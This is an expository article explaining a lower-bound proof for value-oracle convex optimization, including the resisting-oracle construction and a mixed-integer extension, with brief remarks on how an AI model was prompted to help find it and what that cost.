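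A case with GPT-5.5 Pro suggests that prompts can make a large difference. In the post *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes trying the model on two open problems in theoretical computer science that they had first posed in 2015, and getting only partial progress. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, later sent them a solution to one of the problems that the same model had generated, and the researcher credits O'Donnell's prompting. Luck may have played a part, since a model can take a different route each time it runs, but the case shows that one failed conversation is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

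OpenAI recommends stating each instruction once, and tells developers that pro mode does not require them to ask the model to "think harder" or to produce several candidate answers. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, shorter instructions raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut the number of tokens by 41 to 66%. Kerger's prompt repeats its central demand many times and asks for far more than several candidates. Coding tests are a poor guide for Kerger's task, though, because a program usually either passes its tests or fails them, while it is much harder to judge whether a proof of a lower bound is complete. A good share of Kerger's ten-page prompt defines what counts as a complete proof. A shorter prompt with the same definitions might have worked as well.

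### Time and money

By Kerger's count, the model worked for about two and a half hours on the first proof and four on the improved accuracy. He estimates another two hours for checking and auditing the proofs, and four for help with the Lean code. These add up to 12.5 hours, and he puts the total at no more than 15. The figures cover only the model's running time, and he says the project took much longer with his own work included.

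Kerger estimates that the project cost him between $20 and $200. The higher figure is the price of one month of ChatGPT Pro, which he had bought to work on problems like this. The lower figure is the portion of that price he attributes to this project. His plan at first allowed five hours of use a day, so 15 hours correspond to three days, or a tenth of a month. He also reports using less than 10% of his weekly limit. By that measure the cost would be less than $5, but OpenAI raised the limits during the project, and Kerger is not sure that the percentage is accurate.

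A subscriber's share of a flat fee is a poor measure of what the computation cost OpenAI, and Kerger suspects that it cost much more than $20. For scale, OpenAI charged developers $30 per million output tokens for Sol at its release, and pro mode bills all the tokens it uses at the same rate. At that price, $20 pays for about 670,000 output tokens and $200 for about 6.7 million. Kerger reports the length of his runs in hours, not tokens, so their cost can't be calculated from these prices.

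## The hard functions and the oracle that resists

In its precise form, the refined theorem gives a positive constant c and a dimension d₀ such that, for every d ≥ d₀,

Q(d, 10^(−7)/√d) ≥ c · d² / log(d + 1).

So if a deterministic algorithm makes fewer queries than the right-hand side, there is a function in the class for which it returns a point whose value is more than 10^(−7)/√d above the minimum. The logarithm is natural, and the proof gives c = 1/800 for large even d. If d is odd, the hard functions don't depend on one of the coordinates, which makes c slightly smaller. The bound also holds at every finer accuracy.

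The proof needs a family of functions with many hidden numbers, and a rule that lets an adversary answer any query about a function while revealing little about its hidden numbers.

### A family with d²/4 hidden numbers

Let d be even and write m = d/2. Split the coordinates of a point into two halves, x and z, with m numbers in each. The hidden part of the function consists of m vectors w₁, …, w_m, the rows of a matrix W. Each row has m coordinates and length at most τ = 1/(200√m). The function is

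f_W(x, z) = max over i ≤ m of (xᵢ/2 + ⟨wᵢ, z⟩).

The function f_W belongs to the class in the theorem. It is convex because it is the maximum of m linear pieces. The slope of piece i has a single nonzero entry, 1/2, in the x half and the row wᵢ in the z half, so its length is √(1/4 + ‖wᵢ‖²), which is at most 0.50003. Each piece therefore changes by at most 0.50003 times the distance moved, and so does their maximum, which makes f_W 1-Lipschitz. Every piece is 0 at the origin, so f_W(0) = 0.

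The matrix W has m² = d²/4 entries, or 2,500 when d = 100. An algorithm can learn them one at a time. For the j-th entry of row i, it sets xᵢ and zⱼ to 0.7 and every other coordinate to 0. Piece i then has a height of about 0.35, while all the others stay within 0.004 of zero, so the oracle returns 0.35 plus 0.7 times the entry. After d²/4 queries the algorithm knows the whole function and can compute its minimum without querying again. This family therefore can't give a lower bound above d²/4. According to the theorem, no strategy improves on this search by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

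The same functions are easy with a first-order oracle. At the point where xᵢ = 1 and all other coordinates are 0, piece i is larger than all the others, and its slope contains the entire row wᵢ. An algorithm can therefore collect all the rows with d/2 queries. The extra factor of order d arises because a slope gives m numbers about a row, while a value gives only one.

The hidden rows barely change the minimum value of f_W. Without them, f_W would be the maximum of the numbers xᵢ/2, and its minimum in the ball would be −1/(2√m), reached when every xᵢ equals −1/√m and z = 0. An algorithm can return this point without any queries, and f_W has the same value there whatever the rows are, because they have no effect when z = 0. The true minimum is only slightly lower. The maximum of the pieces is at least their average, which is a linear function whose gradient has norm at most √(1/(4m) + τ²),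 so f_W never falls below −√(1/(4m) + τ²) in the ball. At d = 100, the value at this point is −0.0707107, and no function in the family goes below −0.0707143.

In general, the free point is within about 3.5 · 10^(−5)/√d of the minimum. At an accuracy of 10^(−4)/√d, an algorithm could therefore solve every problem in this family without querying the function, which is one reason the theorem's accuracy has such a small constant.

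To get below the free point, an algorithm has to move z in a direction that lowers all the pieces together, roughly opposite to the average of the rows. The average has only m coordinates, so about d/2 queries would be enough if each one returned a fact about the average. But a value of f_W is the maximum of the pieces, so it reveals only the height of the highest piece and that the others are no higher.

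### How the adversary answers

*Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) gives a simple resisting oracle for Lipschitz functions, not necessarily convex, on a box. The oracle answers 0 to every query. If we divide the box into more small cells than there are queries, some cell contains no query, and the function may have a dip there. With ten cells along each of ten axes, an algorithm needs ten billion queries to be sure of finding the dip.

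An algorithm can use convexity to defeat this adversary in 2d + 1 queries. Suppose the adversary answers 0 at the origin and at the two points at distance 1 along every axis, in both directions. Convexity then makes f at most 0 everywhere in the region between these points. If f were negative at some point y in that region, f(−y) would have to be positive, because f(0) = 0 is at most the average of f(y) and f(−y). But −y is also in the region, where f is at most 0. So f is 0 throughout a neighbourhood of the origin, and the origin is a minimizer. To survive on the order of d² queries, an adversary has to reveal something true about the function with each answer, but only a little.

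For each row i, the adversary in the refined proof keeps an uncertainty set Pᵢ, the set of vectors that wᵢ could still be. Every Pᵢ starts as the full ball of radius τ. At a query (x, z), each vector w in Pᵢ would put piece i at the height xᵢ/2 + ⟨w, z⟩. These heights usually vary over Pᵢ, but if earlier answers have narrowed the set so far that every remaining vector gives the same height, the row is constant at this query.

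1. For each row whose height varies, it finds the level rᵢ that exactly 1/(4m) of the volume of Pᵢ reaches or exceeds. For a constant row, rᵢ is the constant height.
2. It takes the largest of these levels and calls it r.
3. If a varying row attains r, the update is informative. The adversary takes the first such row, say row i, and answers with a height y that is at least r and that piece i can still reach. It cuts Pᵢ down to the slice of vectors that put piece i at exactly y. From every other set it removes the vectors that would put their piece above y.
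4. If only constant rows attain r, the update is noninformative. The adversary answers r and removes from every set the vectors that would put their piece above r.

A slice has one dimension fewer than the set it comes from. Slicing a ball gives a disc, slicing a disc gives a line segment, and slicing a segment gives a point. The adversary measures each set in its own dimension, using area for a disc and length for a segment, so a set still has positive size after losing a dimension.

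The adversary must choose y carefully in step 3, because a slice near the top of Pᵢ may be tiny. Let V be the volume of Pᵢ. The cap of vectors that reach height rᵢ or more has volume V/(4m), and it is at most 2τ thick because it lies inside the ball. Volume is thickness times average slice size, so the average slice through the cap has size at least V/(8mτ). Some slice is at least as large as the average, and the adversary answers with the height of one such slice. This need not be the lowest slice in the cap, because the cap may widen towards the top.

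The level 1/(4m) is a compromise between answering too high and answering too low. If the adversary answered with the greatest height that any piece could reach, the other sets would lose nothing, but the slice of Pᵢ would often be a single point. One query would then reveal a complete row, just as a subgradient does. If the adversary answered with a median height, it could keep a large slice of Pᵢ, but a single query could halve all the other sets. The volume argument that finishes the proof would then give a bound of only order d. At level 1/(4m), each of the other sets loses at most 1/(4m) of its volume. There are fewer than m of them, so the product of their volumes falls by less than a quarter.

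### Why every combination fits the answers

After any number of queries, if the rows of W are formed by choosing one vector from each of the m sets, in any combination, then f_W has exactly the values the adversary has given at every queried point. This property is called the product invariant because the set of all such combinations is the Cartesian product P₁ × … × P_m.

The invariant holds before the first query because there are no answers to reproduce. Suppose it holds when a new query arrives. In an informative update, every vector left in Pᵢ puts piece i at height y, and every vector left in another set puts its piece at y or lower, so the maximum is y for every combination. In a noninformative update, a constant row has height r for every vector left in its set, and no other piece is higher, so the maximum is r. The older answers remain correct because the adversary only removes vectors,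 so any combination available now was available before and already reproduced them.

The sets also never become empty. The choice of y gives the slice of Pᵢ positive size. For any other row that varies, the answer is at least as high as the row's level rⱼ, so the removed vectors all lie in the top 1/(4m) of that row's set. A constant row's set loses no vectors, since the row's height is at most r.

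The adversary could therefore stop after any query, pick a vector from each set, and produce a single function that matches the entire transcript exactly.

The product omits some functions in the family that fit the answers. Suppose the adversary has answered y and sliced P₁. Other functions also have the value y at that point, but in them piece 1 lies lower and piece 2 reaches y. The adversary can discard these because it needs only two suitable functions to remain at the end. Discarding them keeps the sets independent, so a choice in P₁ never restricts the choice in P₂. The set of all functions that fit would have to be split into cases according to which piece was on top at each query.

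Discarding those functions also makes the bound slightly stronger. At each query, the same piece is on top for every remaining combination, so the oracle could identify that piece along with the value and the algorithm still couldn't tell the combinations apart. In their proof for randomized algorithms, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately record the top piece with each value, although the algorithm receives only the value. The hidden vector of the top piece then lies on a slice, and each of the other hidden vectors lies on one side of a plane.

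### What happens to the unlimited digits

The shortcut through memory fails because an exact answer can have unlimited digits. This isn't a problem for the argument here, since the product invariant doesn't involve counting the bits in an answer.

The adversary computes y from only the query and the current sets. It hasn't chosen any row yet, so the digits of y can't encode a hidden matrix. Someone who knew the adversary's rule, including how it picks among the permitted heights, could predict every answer exactly. Each answer gives the algorithm one linear equation for one row and an upper limit on the height of each other piece.

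The trick for reading many digits from one value works when the hidden coordinates must be digits, but not when they can be any real numbers. Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, and an algorithm queries in the direction (1, 1/10) and gets 3.5 after removing known factors. If the coordinates are digits from 0 to 9, the vector must be (3, 5), so one value reveals both. If they can be any real numbers, (3.2, 3) and (3.5, 0) also fit, as does every other point on the line through them. The rows of the hard functions can be any vectors in a ball, so the equation from one answer removes only one dimension out of m, regardless of how many digits the answer has or which direction the algorithm chose.

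Discontinuous rules don't help the algorithm either. Even if it bases its next query on the thousandth digit of y, the adversary waits for that query and then applies the same four steps, which work for every point of the ball.

### The smallest case, worked through

The smallest case in which the adversary can choose between rows is m = 2, so d = 4. There are two rows with two coordinates each, and τ = 1/(200√2), or about 0.0035. Both uncertainty sets start as discs of radius τ, and the level in step 1 is the one with 1/(4m) = 1/8 of the area at or above it.

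Let the first query be x = (0, 0), z = (1, 0). The height of each piece is then the first coordinate of its row. A vertical line about 0.635τ from the centre of a disc of radius τ cuts off an eighth of the disc. This follows from the formula (arccos c − c√(1 − c²))/π for the share of a unit disc beyond a line at distance c from its centre, which gives 0.125 at c = 0.635.

The two rows are tied at r = 0.635τ, and the adversary takes row 1. It may answer with r if the slice at that distance is long enough. The slice is a chord of length 2√(1 − 0.635²)τ, or about 1.55τ, and the rule requires at least πτ²/(16τ), or about 0.2τ. Every answer up to about 0.995τ would give a long enough chord, but the chords get shorter towards the edge. So the oracle returns 0.635τ, which is about 0.00224. P₁ shrinks from a disc to a chord, and P₂ loses the eighth of its area that lies beyond the line.

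The invariant holds for two choices of rows that point in quite different directions. With w₁ = (0.635τ, 0.5τ) and w₂ = (−0.2τ, 0.9τ), the value at the query point is the larger of 0.635τ and −0.2τ. With w₁ = (0.635τ, −0.7τ) and w₂ = (0.6τ, −0.3τ), it is the larger of 0.635τ and 0.6τ. Both functions return 0.635τ.

The table continues the run for three more queries. In each informative update the adversary again answers with r.

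| Query | Answer | P₁ afterwards | P₂ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (0, 0), z = (1, 0) | 0.635τ | Chord of length 1.55τ | Disc without its outer eighth |
| x = (0, 0), z = (0, 1) | 0.663τ | Chord trimmed to 1.44τ | Chord of length 1.38τ |
| x = (0, 0), z = (1, 0) again | 0.635τ | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| x = (0, 0.1τ), z = (1/2, 0) | 0.317τ | Unchanged | Chord trimmed to 1.28τ |

At the second query, the heights are the second coordinates. The top eighth of the chord P₁ starts at 0.580τ and the top eighth of P₂ starts at 0.663τ, so this time row 2 loses a dimension. Row 1 also loses the part of its chord above 0.663τ, about 7 percent of the chord's length. The algorithm started with four unknown numbers, and each of the two exact values it has received fixed one of them. Each row can still be any point on a segment longer than τ.

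The third query repeats the first. Row 1 is now constant, since every vector on its chord has first coordinate 0.635τ. The top eighth of P₂ starts at only 0.462τ, so the constant row alone attains r. The adversary answers 0.635τ as before and removes nothing, because no vector left in P₂ has a larger first coordinate.

A repeated query must get the same answer for any m, since a fixed function returns the same value each time. If the earlier answer was y, then by the invariant every combination still gives a maximum of exactly y at that point. No piece can rise above y, because a combination that included such a vector would have a larger maximum. At least one row must be constant at y, because otherwise picking a vector below y from every set would give a smaller maximum. In a row that varies, the vectors at exactly y form a slice with zero volume, so the level that the top 1/(4m) reaches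 is strictly below y. Only constant rows attain r = y, so the adversary repeats its answer and leaves all the sets unchanged, and the algorithm uses up a query without gaining any information.

A noninformative update at a new point can still shrink one of the adversary's sets, as the last row of the table shows. There the constant row has height 0.317τ. Piece 2 could reach 0.367τ, but only a small part of its set would take it above the constant row, and the top eighth starts at 0.281τ. The adversary answers 0.317τ and trims about 7 percent from the chord of row 2, which shortens P₂ but doesn't reduce the dimension of any set. Over a long run, the adversary therefore has to track both the number of dimensions it has given up, which is at most one per query, and the volume it has lost.

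## From leftover uncertainty to a wrong answer

Both kinds of loss have an upper bound that depends only on T, the number of queries. In the second half of the proof, Kerger adds up the losses over all the rows and shows that most of the sets are still large when T is small compared with m²/log m. He then uses what is left of the sets to build two functions that fit the same answers but have different minimizers.

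### Two budgets

Each of the m uncertainty sets starts with m dimensions, for a total of m². A query removes one dimension from one set if it is informative and none otherwise, so T queries remove at most T dimensions. With d = 1,000, there are 500 sets with a total of 250,000 dimensions, and 346 queries remove at most 346 of them.

Volume is harder to add up, because a disc has an area and a segment has a length. To put all the sets on one scale, Kerger compares each of them with a ball. A set Pᵢ that still has k dimensions fits inside a k-dimensional ball of radius τ, and ρᵢ is the share of that ball's volume that it fills. Every ρᵢ starts at 1. A query can reduce the product of all these shares in two ways:

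- Trimming leaves the product with at least 3/4 of its value, even if it happens to all m sets at once.
- Slicing leaves a set of volume V with a slice of size at least V/(8mτ). The ball for comparison also loses a dimension, and its volume may shrink by a factor as small as τ/√m in the process. After allowing for this, the set's share is at least 1/(8m^(3/2)) of what it was.

One query therefore divides the product by at most (32/3) · m^(3/2), which is about 119,000 when m = 500. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If log(1/ρᵢ) is the volume loss of row i, the losses of all the rows add up to at most

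T · log((32/3) · m^(3/2)) ≤ 4T · log(em),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm, so that log(em) = 1 + log m.

### At least half the rows stay large

Suppose the algorithm makes T queries, where T is at most 0.01 · m²/log(em). The rows lose at most T dimensions in total, so at most T/(0.04m) ≤ m/4 of them lose more than 4 percent of their m dimensions. The volume losses add up to at most 0.04m², so at most m/4 rows have a loss above 0.16m. Excluding both groups leaves at least m/2 good rows, each with at least 0.96m dimensions and a volume loss of at most 0.16m.

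For d = 1,000, the permitted number of queries is 346. At most 16 of the 500 rows can have lost more than 20 dimensions, and at most 125 can have a volume loss above 80. That leaves at least 359 good rows, and the proof needs only 250.

A set with a volume loss of 80 fills only about 2 · 10^(−35) of its ball. But volume is very sensitive to size in hundreds of dimensions, and shrinking the radius of a 480-dimensional ball by 15 percent causes about the same loss. A better measure is the volume radius, the radius of the ball that has the same volume as the set. For a k-dimensional set it is τ · ρᵢ^(1/k), and for every good row this is at least e^(−1/6) · τ, or about 0.85τ.

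The logarithm in the theorem comes from the volume budget. Each slice can add about 1.5 · log m to a row's volume loss, so this budget runs out before the dimension limit does. With the dimension limit alone, the same argument would allow 0.01 · m² queries, with no logarithm, because it would take that many to push a quarter of the rows past their 4 percent limit.

### One direction in which the sets are jointly wide

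An algorithm can improve on the free point only by moving roughly opposite to the average of the rows, so the adversary needs two choices of rows whose averages are far apart. For this, it needs a single direction in which many sets are wide. Having large sets does not guarantee this. If one set is long from north to south and another from east to west, moving each row along its set's long axis may hardly change the average.

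The width of a set in a given direction is the distance between the two planes perpendicular to that direction that just enclose the set. The mean width is the average over all directions, which is 2r for a ball of radius r. Urysohn's inequality, as stated in Aubrun and Szarek's *Tensor products of convex sets and the volume of separable states*, is that the ball has the smallest mean width of all convex bodies of a given volume. According to *An in-depth study of ball-bodies* (2025), no other shape attains this minimum. In the plane, a disc of area 1 has a mean width of about 1.13, a square of the same area about 1.27, and a 10 by 0.1 rectangle about 6.4.

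So a set's mean width is at least twice its volume radius, whatever shape the algorithm's queries have cut it into. For a good row, this lower bound is about 1.69τ, which Kerger rounds down to τ.

The average here covers only the directions in which the set extends, and these differ from row to row. Kerger handles this by drawing one direction θ at random from the whole m-dimensional space. A flat set has no width perpendicular to itself, so its width along θ depends only on the part of θ that lies along the set.

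1. For a set with k dimensions, the squared length of that part averages k/m, which is at least 0.96 for a good row. The length is at most 1, so it is never smaller than its own square, and it also averages at least 0.96.
2. The part is equally likely to point in any direction along the set, independently of its length. The set's expected width in the direction θ is therefore at least 0.96 times its mean width. Kerger needs only τ/2.
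3. Expected widths add up, even though all the sets share the same θ. With at least m/2 good rows, their total expected width is at least mτ/4.
4. Some direction does at least as well as the average, so there is a θ in which the good sets have a total width of at least mτ/4.

The argument doesn't identify this direction, but the proof only needs it to exist. The random draw appears only in the proof, and the adversary remains deterministic.

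### Two functions for one transcript

For each good row, let wᵢ⁺ be the vector in Pᵢ that lies furthest along θ, and let wᵢ⁻ be the one that lies furthest in the opposite direction. For each remaining row, the adversary picks any vector in Pᵢ and uses it as both wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻. These vectors form the rows of two matrices, W⁺ and W⁻. Each matrix contains one vector from every Pᵢ, so by the product invariant both corresponding functions have exactly the recorded values at all the queried points. The algorithm therefore makes the same queries on both functions and returns the same output.

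The four-query run with d = 4 from the worked example shows how much the two can differ. After the last query, row 1 can be anywhere on a vertical chord and row 2 anywhere on a horizontal one. Let θ be the diagonal direction halfway between the two axes.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Average of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| W⁺ | (0.635τ, 0.663τ) | (0.535τ, 0.663τ) | (0.585τ, 0.663τ) |
| W⁻ | (0.635τ, −0.773τ) | (−0.749τ, 0.663τ) | (−0.057τ, −0.055τ) |

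At the first query, the value is the larger of the two first coordinates, 0.635τ for both matrices. At the second, it is the larger of the two second coordinates, 0.663τ for both. The matrices also give equal values at the other two queries. But one matrix's average points up and to the right with a length of about 0.88τ, while the other's is close to zero.

### Where the minimum lies

The slopes of f_W's pieces determine its minimizer. Piece i has slope vᵢ = (eᵢ/2, wᵢ), where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector in the x half. The m slopes are points in d-dimensional space, and they are the corners of a polytope K. The points of K are the weighted averages of the slopes, with nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. Let p be the point of K nearest the origin. The minimizer q* is the point at distance 1 from the origin in the direction opposite p, and the minimum value is −‖p‖.

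Every slope v has an inner product of at least ‖p‖² with p. If some slope had a smaller one, a small step from p towards v would lead to a point of K nearer the origin, which contradicts the choice of p. Every piece therefore has a height of −‖p‖ or less at q*, so f_W is at most −‖p‖ there. No point q in the ball gives a lower value. Since p is a weighted average of the slopes, the highest piece at q is at least ⟨p, q⟩, which is never below −‖p‖.

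Finding the minimizer thus comes down to finding the weights that bring the average slope closest to the origin. The squared distance is

¼ · (λ₁² + … + λ_m²) + ‖λ₁w₁ + … + λ_m w_m‖².

The first term is smallest, at 1/(4m), when every weight equals 1/m. The second term, a squared length, is at most τ², which is 10,000 times smaller than 1/(4m), so the rows have very little influence on the weights.

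Kerger makes this exact with the condition for a minimum. First, every weight must be positive, because shifting a little weight from a heavy piece to one with none would reduce the distance. At the minimum, shifting weight between any two pieces then makes no difference to first order, so λᵢ/4 + ⟨wᵢ, z⟩ has the same value for every i, where z is the weighted average of the rows. Comparing each piece with the average over all of them gives

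λᵢ = 1/m + 4⟨μ − wᵢ, z⟩,

where μ is the plain average of the rows. The vector μ − wᵢ has length at most 2τ and z has length at most τ, so λᵢ differs from 1/m by at most 8τ² = 0.0002/m. For d = 1,000, every weight lies between 0.0019996 and 0.0020004. The z half of p is therefore almost exactly the plain average of the rows. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues rely on a similar fact in their proof for randomized algorithms, where a good output must point largely against the sum of the hidden vectors.

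### How far apart the minimizers are

Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the nearest points for the two matrices. Switching from W⁻ to W⁺ moves the good rows by a total of at least mτ/4 along θ, so the unweighted average of the rows moves by at least τ/4 along θ. The slightly unequal weights can reduce this by at most 0.0004τ, so p⁺ and p⁻ are more than τ/5 apart.

The minimizers are these two points, reversed in direction and scaled to length 1. Both p⁺ and p⁻ have a length between 1/(2√m) and 1.00005 times that, and τ is one hundredth of 1/(2√m), so scaling turns a distance of τ/5 into about 1/500. Scaling also removes any part of the distance that comes from the two points having different lengths, but this part is at most about 1/20,000. The minimizers are therefore more than 1/600 apart for every d. In the four-dimensional example, they are about 1/100 apart.

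By the triangle inequality, the algorithm's single output is more than 1/1,200 away from at least one of the two minimizers. To turn this distance into an error in the function value, Kerger uses a growth inequality. For every q in the ball,

f_W(q) − min f_W ≥ (‖p‖/2) · ‖q − q*‖².

This follows from the bound f_W(q) ≥ ⟨p, q⟩. The right-hand side equals the minimum, −‖p‖, at q*. Elsewhere in the ball, it exceeds −‖p‖ by an amount at least proportional to the squared distance from q*, because the ball curves away from the plane that touches it at q*.

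With ‖p‖ at least 1/(2√m) and a distance of more than 1/1,200, the error on one of the two functions is more than

1/(4√m) · (1/1,200)² = 1/(5,760,000 · √m).

Since m = d/2, this is about 2.5 · 10^(−7)/√d, comfortably above the 10^(−7)/√d in the theorem. The algorithm fails.

The proof has to move many rows at once because the growth inequality squares the distance. If a single row could move by about τ while the others stayed fixed, the average would shift by only τ/m, and the minimizers would be on the order of 1/m apart. Squaring this distance and multiplying by 1/√m gives an error of order d^(−5/2). An adversary with one free row could therefore defeat only algorithms with a far finer accuracy guarantee than d^(−1/2). An error of order d^(−1/2) requires on the order of m free rows.

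Most of this half of the proof is standard convex geometry. The description of the minimizer combines textbook facts about support functions (maxima of linear functions over a convex set) and nearest points. The comparison of ball volumes takes a short calculation with integrals. Urysohn's inequality, cited from Rolf Schneider's textbook on convex bodies, is the one deep result that Kerger takes from elsewhere. It is also the main obstacle to checking the refined proof in Lean. The parts specific to this problem are the product of uncertainty sets, which lets every row vary independently, and the choice of a τ small enough to keep the weights nearly equal.

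### What the constants amount to

The argument rules out every algorithm that makes at most 0.01 · m²/log(em) queries. For d = 1,000 this expression is 346.5, so at least 347 queries are necessary. The older first-order bound is stronger here, giving about 1,000 queries at this accuracy. The new bound first exceeds d at d = 3,374.

| Dimension d | Older bound, about d | Queries necessary by the new proof | Queries that reveal every hidden entry, d²/4 |
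|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 347 | 250,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 26,300 | 25 million |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | about 2.1 million | 2.5 billion |

Both lower bounds hold at every dimension in the theorem's range, so the larger one gives the stronger guarantee. At d = 1,000, the new bound guarantees nothing beyond the older one, and the proof leaves open any requirement between 347 and 250,000 queries for this family of functions.

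The theorem concerns how the requirement grows with d. From d = 10,000 to d = 100,000, the older bound rises tenfold and the new one about eightyfold. Replacing the factor 0.01 with another fixed number would change where the new bound overtakes the old one, but not the eightyfold rise. For large enough d, the new bound exceeds any bound of order d, however large that bound's constant.

The query count and the error are small partly because the proof rounds for convenience. It allows each query a volume loss of 4 · log(em), about 29 when m = 500, but the loss derived above is at most 11.7. Using the smaller figure without changing any other step would raise the count for d = 1,000 from 347 to 856, which is still below d. Kerger also replaces a total width of about 0.81mτ with mτ/4, which makes the final error smaller than it needs to be. He had no reason to keep these constant factors, because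 they do not affect the growth rate.

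## The extension to yes-or-no variables

Kerger also extends the lower bound to problems in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Such variables represent yes-or-no decisions. An engineer planning a heating plant, for example, may have to decide which of ten optional components to include and also set a hundred temperatures, flow rates and pipe sizes. A simulator computes the yearly cost of any complete design, and the engineer wants the cheapest one.

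If the cost is convex, this is a mixed-integer convex optimization problem. In Kerger's model, a function F(x, y) depends on a vector x of n binary variables and a vector y of d continuous variables between −1 and 1. Each of the 2^n ways to fix x leaves a continuous problem in y, called a fiber. On each fiber, F is 1-Lipschitz in y, but it may change by any amount from one fiber to another.

F is also defined at fractional points, where some binary variables lie between 0 and 1, and it is convex over the whole region. An algorithm may query fractional points, but the binary variables in its final answer must be 0 or 1. Some real simulators can't evaluate fractional points, such as a design with half a component. *A Method for Convex Black-Box Integer Global Optimization* (2019) calls integer constraints unrelaxable in such cases and mentions the design of materials, where each atom must come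 from a finite set. A lower bound that holds with fractional queries also holds without them, since the algorithm then has fewer options.

At an accuracy of order 1/√d, the corollary reads

c · 2^n · d² / log(d + 1) ≤ Q ≤ C · 2^n · d² · log²(d + 1),

with positive constants c and C that depend on neither n nor d. The bounds hold for every n ≥ 1 and every sufficiently large d.

For many functions, an algorithm can avoid searching every fiber. If each optional component adds or saves a fixed amount, the algorithm can find which ones to include with n + 1 queries, one for the plant without any of them and one for each component on its own. It then has to search only one fiber. According to the corollary, some other convex functions don't allow this reduction in queries. Such functions can be convex because no corner of a cube lies between other corners, so the values on one fiber need not be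 related to those on another.

### The upper bound: one run per fiber

The upper bound comes from running Protasov's method on each fiber. Opposite corners of the box of y values are 2√d apart, so a 1-Lipschitz function varies by at most 2√d over it. An accuracy of order 1/√d is therefore a relative error of order 1/d, and each run takes on the order of d² log² d queries. The algorithm then evaluates the 2^n resulting points and returns the one with the lowest value. This point is accurate enough because its value is no higher than that of the point from the best fiber, which already meets the required accuracy.

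This method never queries a fractional point, so it also works with unrelaxable constraints. *A Method for Convex Black-Box Integer Global Optimization* suggests using the same split for mixed problems, evaluating each integer choice by optimizing the continuous variables with that choice fixed.

### The transfer theorem

For the lower bound, Kerger uses a theorem he had helped prove in *Information complexity of mixed-integer convex optimization* (Basu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The theorem concerns a family of convex functions on a box [−R, R]^d that all have the same minimum value. If every algorithm needs at least ℓ queries to reach accuracy ε on this family, then with n integer variables every algorithm needs at least 2^(n−1) · ℓ. The theorem covers many kinds of oracle. Basu and colleagues used it in their later paper on bit and inner-product oracles to reduce a conjecture about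 mixed-integer problems to the continuous case.

The proof puts a hard continuous function on each fiber and joins them so that no query reveals anything about two fibers at once. Take one binary and one continuous variable, with |y − 0.5| on the fiber x = 0 and |y + 0.5| on the fiber x = 1. Both functions have minimum 0. Let each one fall by 3 per unit of distance from its own fiber, and stop it at 0. The joined function is the larger of the two results:

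F(x, y) = max{ |y − 0.5| − 3x, |y + 0.5| − 3(1 − x), 0 }.

The extended function is convex, and on each fiber it equals the function placed there. A query at x = 0.1, y = −0.5 returns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The algorithm can add back the 0.3 and find that the first function is 1 at y = −0.5, but it learns nothing about the second. At x = 0.5 both functions have dropped to 0 for every y, so the oracle returns their common minimum, which the algorithm may already know.

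With n binary variables, the same construction uses 2^n functions, and a fractional query can reveal information only about the nearest fiber. This requires every function to reach the common minimum by halfway to another fiber, so the slope must be at least twice the amount by which the functions vary over the box. Basu and colleagues use a slope of 3MR, where M limits how fast the functions change when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. But functions in their class can vary by up to 2MR, which requires a slope of 4MR. The theorem still holds because the class allows any slope between fibers. Kerger applies it to functions that vary by less than half of MR, for which 3MR is enough.

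The adversary then plays a separate game on each fiber, and counts a fractional query towards the nearest one.

1. For the first ℓ − 1 queries to a fiber, it answers as in the continuous problem. Afterwards, several functions still fit the answers but have no ε-accurate point in common.
2. At the ℓ-th query it gives the fiber up and commits to the maximum of those functions. The maximum fits all the earlier answers, because the functions agree at every queried point. Its minimum is more than ε above the common minimum, since a lower point would be ε-accurate for all of them.
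3. If the algorithm makes fewer than 2^n · ℓ queries in total, some fiber has received fewer than ℓ. The adversary puts maxima of this kind on all the other fibers, so every ε-accurate point lies on this one, where the algorithm still can't tell which function it faces.

Steps 2 and 3 work only if all the functions have the same minimum value. If their minima differed, the same height could be close to one function's minimum and far above another's, so comparing heights would not show whether a fiber was worth searching.

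The theorem gives 2^(n−1) instead of 2^n because, for some oracles, the adversary has to ask two questions about a fiber to answer one query. It first asks whether the joined function has reached the common minimum at that point, then asks for the information the algorithm requested. The adversary can answer both questions with one exact value, so the same argument would give 2^n for the value oracle. Kerger uses the theorem as it stands because the factor of two only changes the constant.

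### Fitting the hard functions to the theorem

The functions f_W from the continuous proof don't meet two of the theorem's conditions. Their minimum values differ slightly, while the theorem requires them to be equal, and they are defined on a ball rather than a box. Basu and colleagues conjecture a version of the theorem for problems with constraints but have not proved it, so Kerger cannot apply the theorem by treating the ball as a feasible region inside the box.

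The minimum values lie in an interval of length about 3.5 · 10^(−5)/√d, which is about 350 times the accuracy ε = 10^(−7)/√d. Raising every function to the top of the interval wherever it falls below would remove this variation, but it would also make the problem trivial. The top of the interval is the value at the free point, so the free point would minimize every function, and an algorithm can return it without any queries.

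Kerger first sorts the functions by minimum value into 708 bins, each covering a range of at most ε/2. At least one bin must contain a hard family. If every bin had a fast algorithm, one could run all 708 without knowing the right bin, evaluate the points they return, and keep the lowest. Algorithms for the wrong bins may return bad points, but these do no harm. If the slowest algorithm needs T queries, this procedure needs at most 708T + 708, which can't be smaller than the lower bound for the full family. The argument doesn't show which bin is hard, but it can't be the top one, because the free point already solves every function there.

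Within the hard bin, Kerger raises each function to the bin's upper end, β, wherever it falls below β. All the functions now have the minimum β, and no function's minimum has risen by more than ε/2. This flooring requires no extra queries, because anyone who knows the value of f_W can compute the floored value.

The last repair extends the functions from the ball to the box. The formula for f_W is defined everywhere, but outside the ball it can give values far below its minimum in the ball. At d = 100, that minimum is about −0.07, while the value at the corner of the box where every coordinate is −1 is about −0.5. Kerger therefore adds a penalty equal to the distance from the ball. That corner is 10 from the origin and 9 from the ball, so its value rises to about 8.5.

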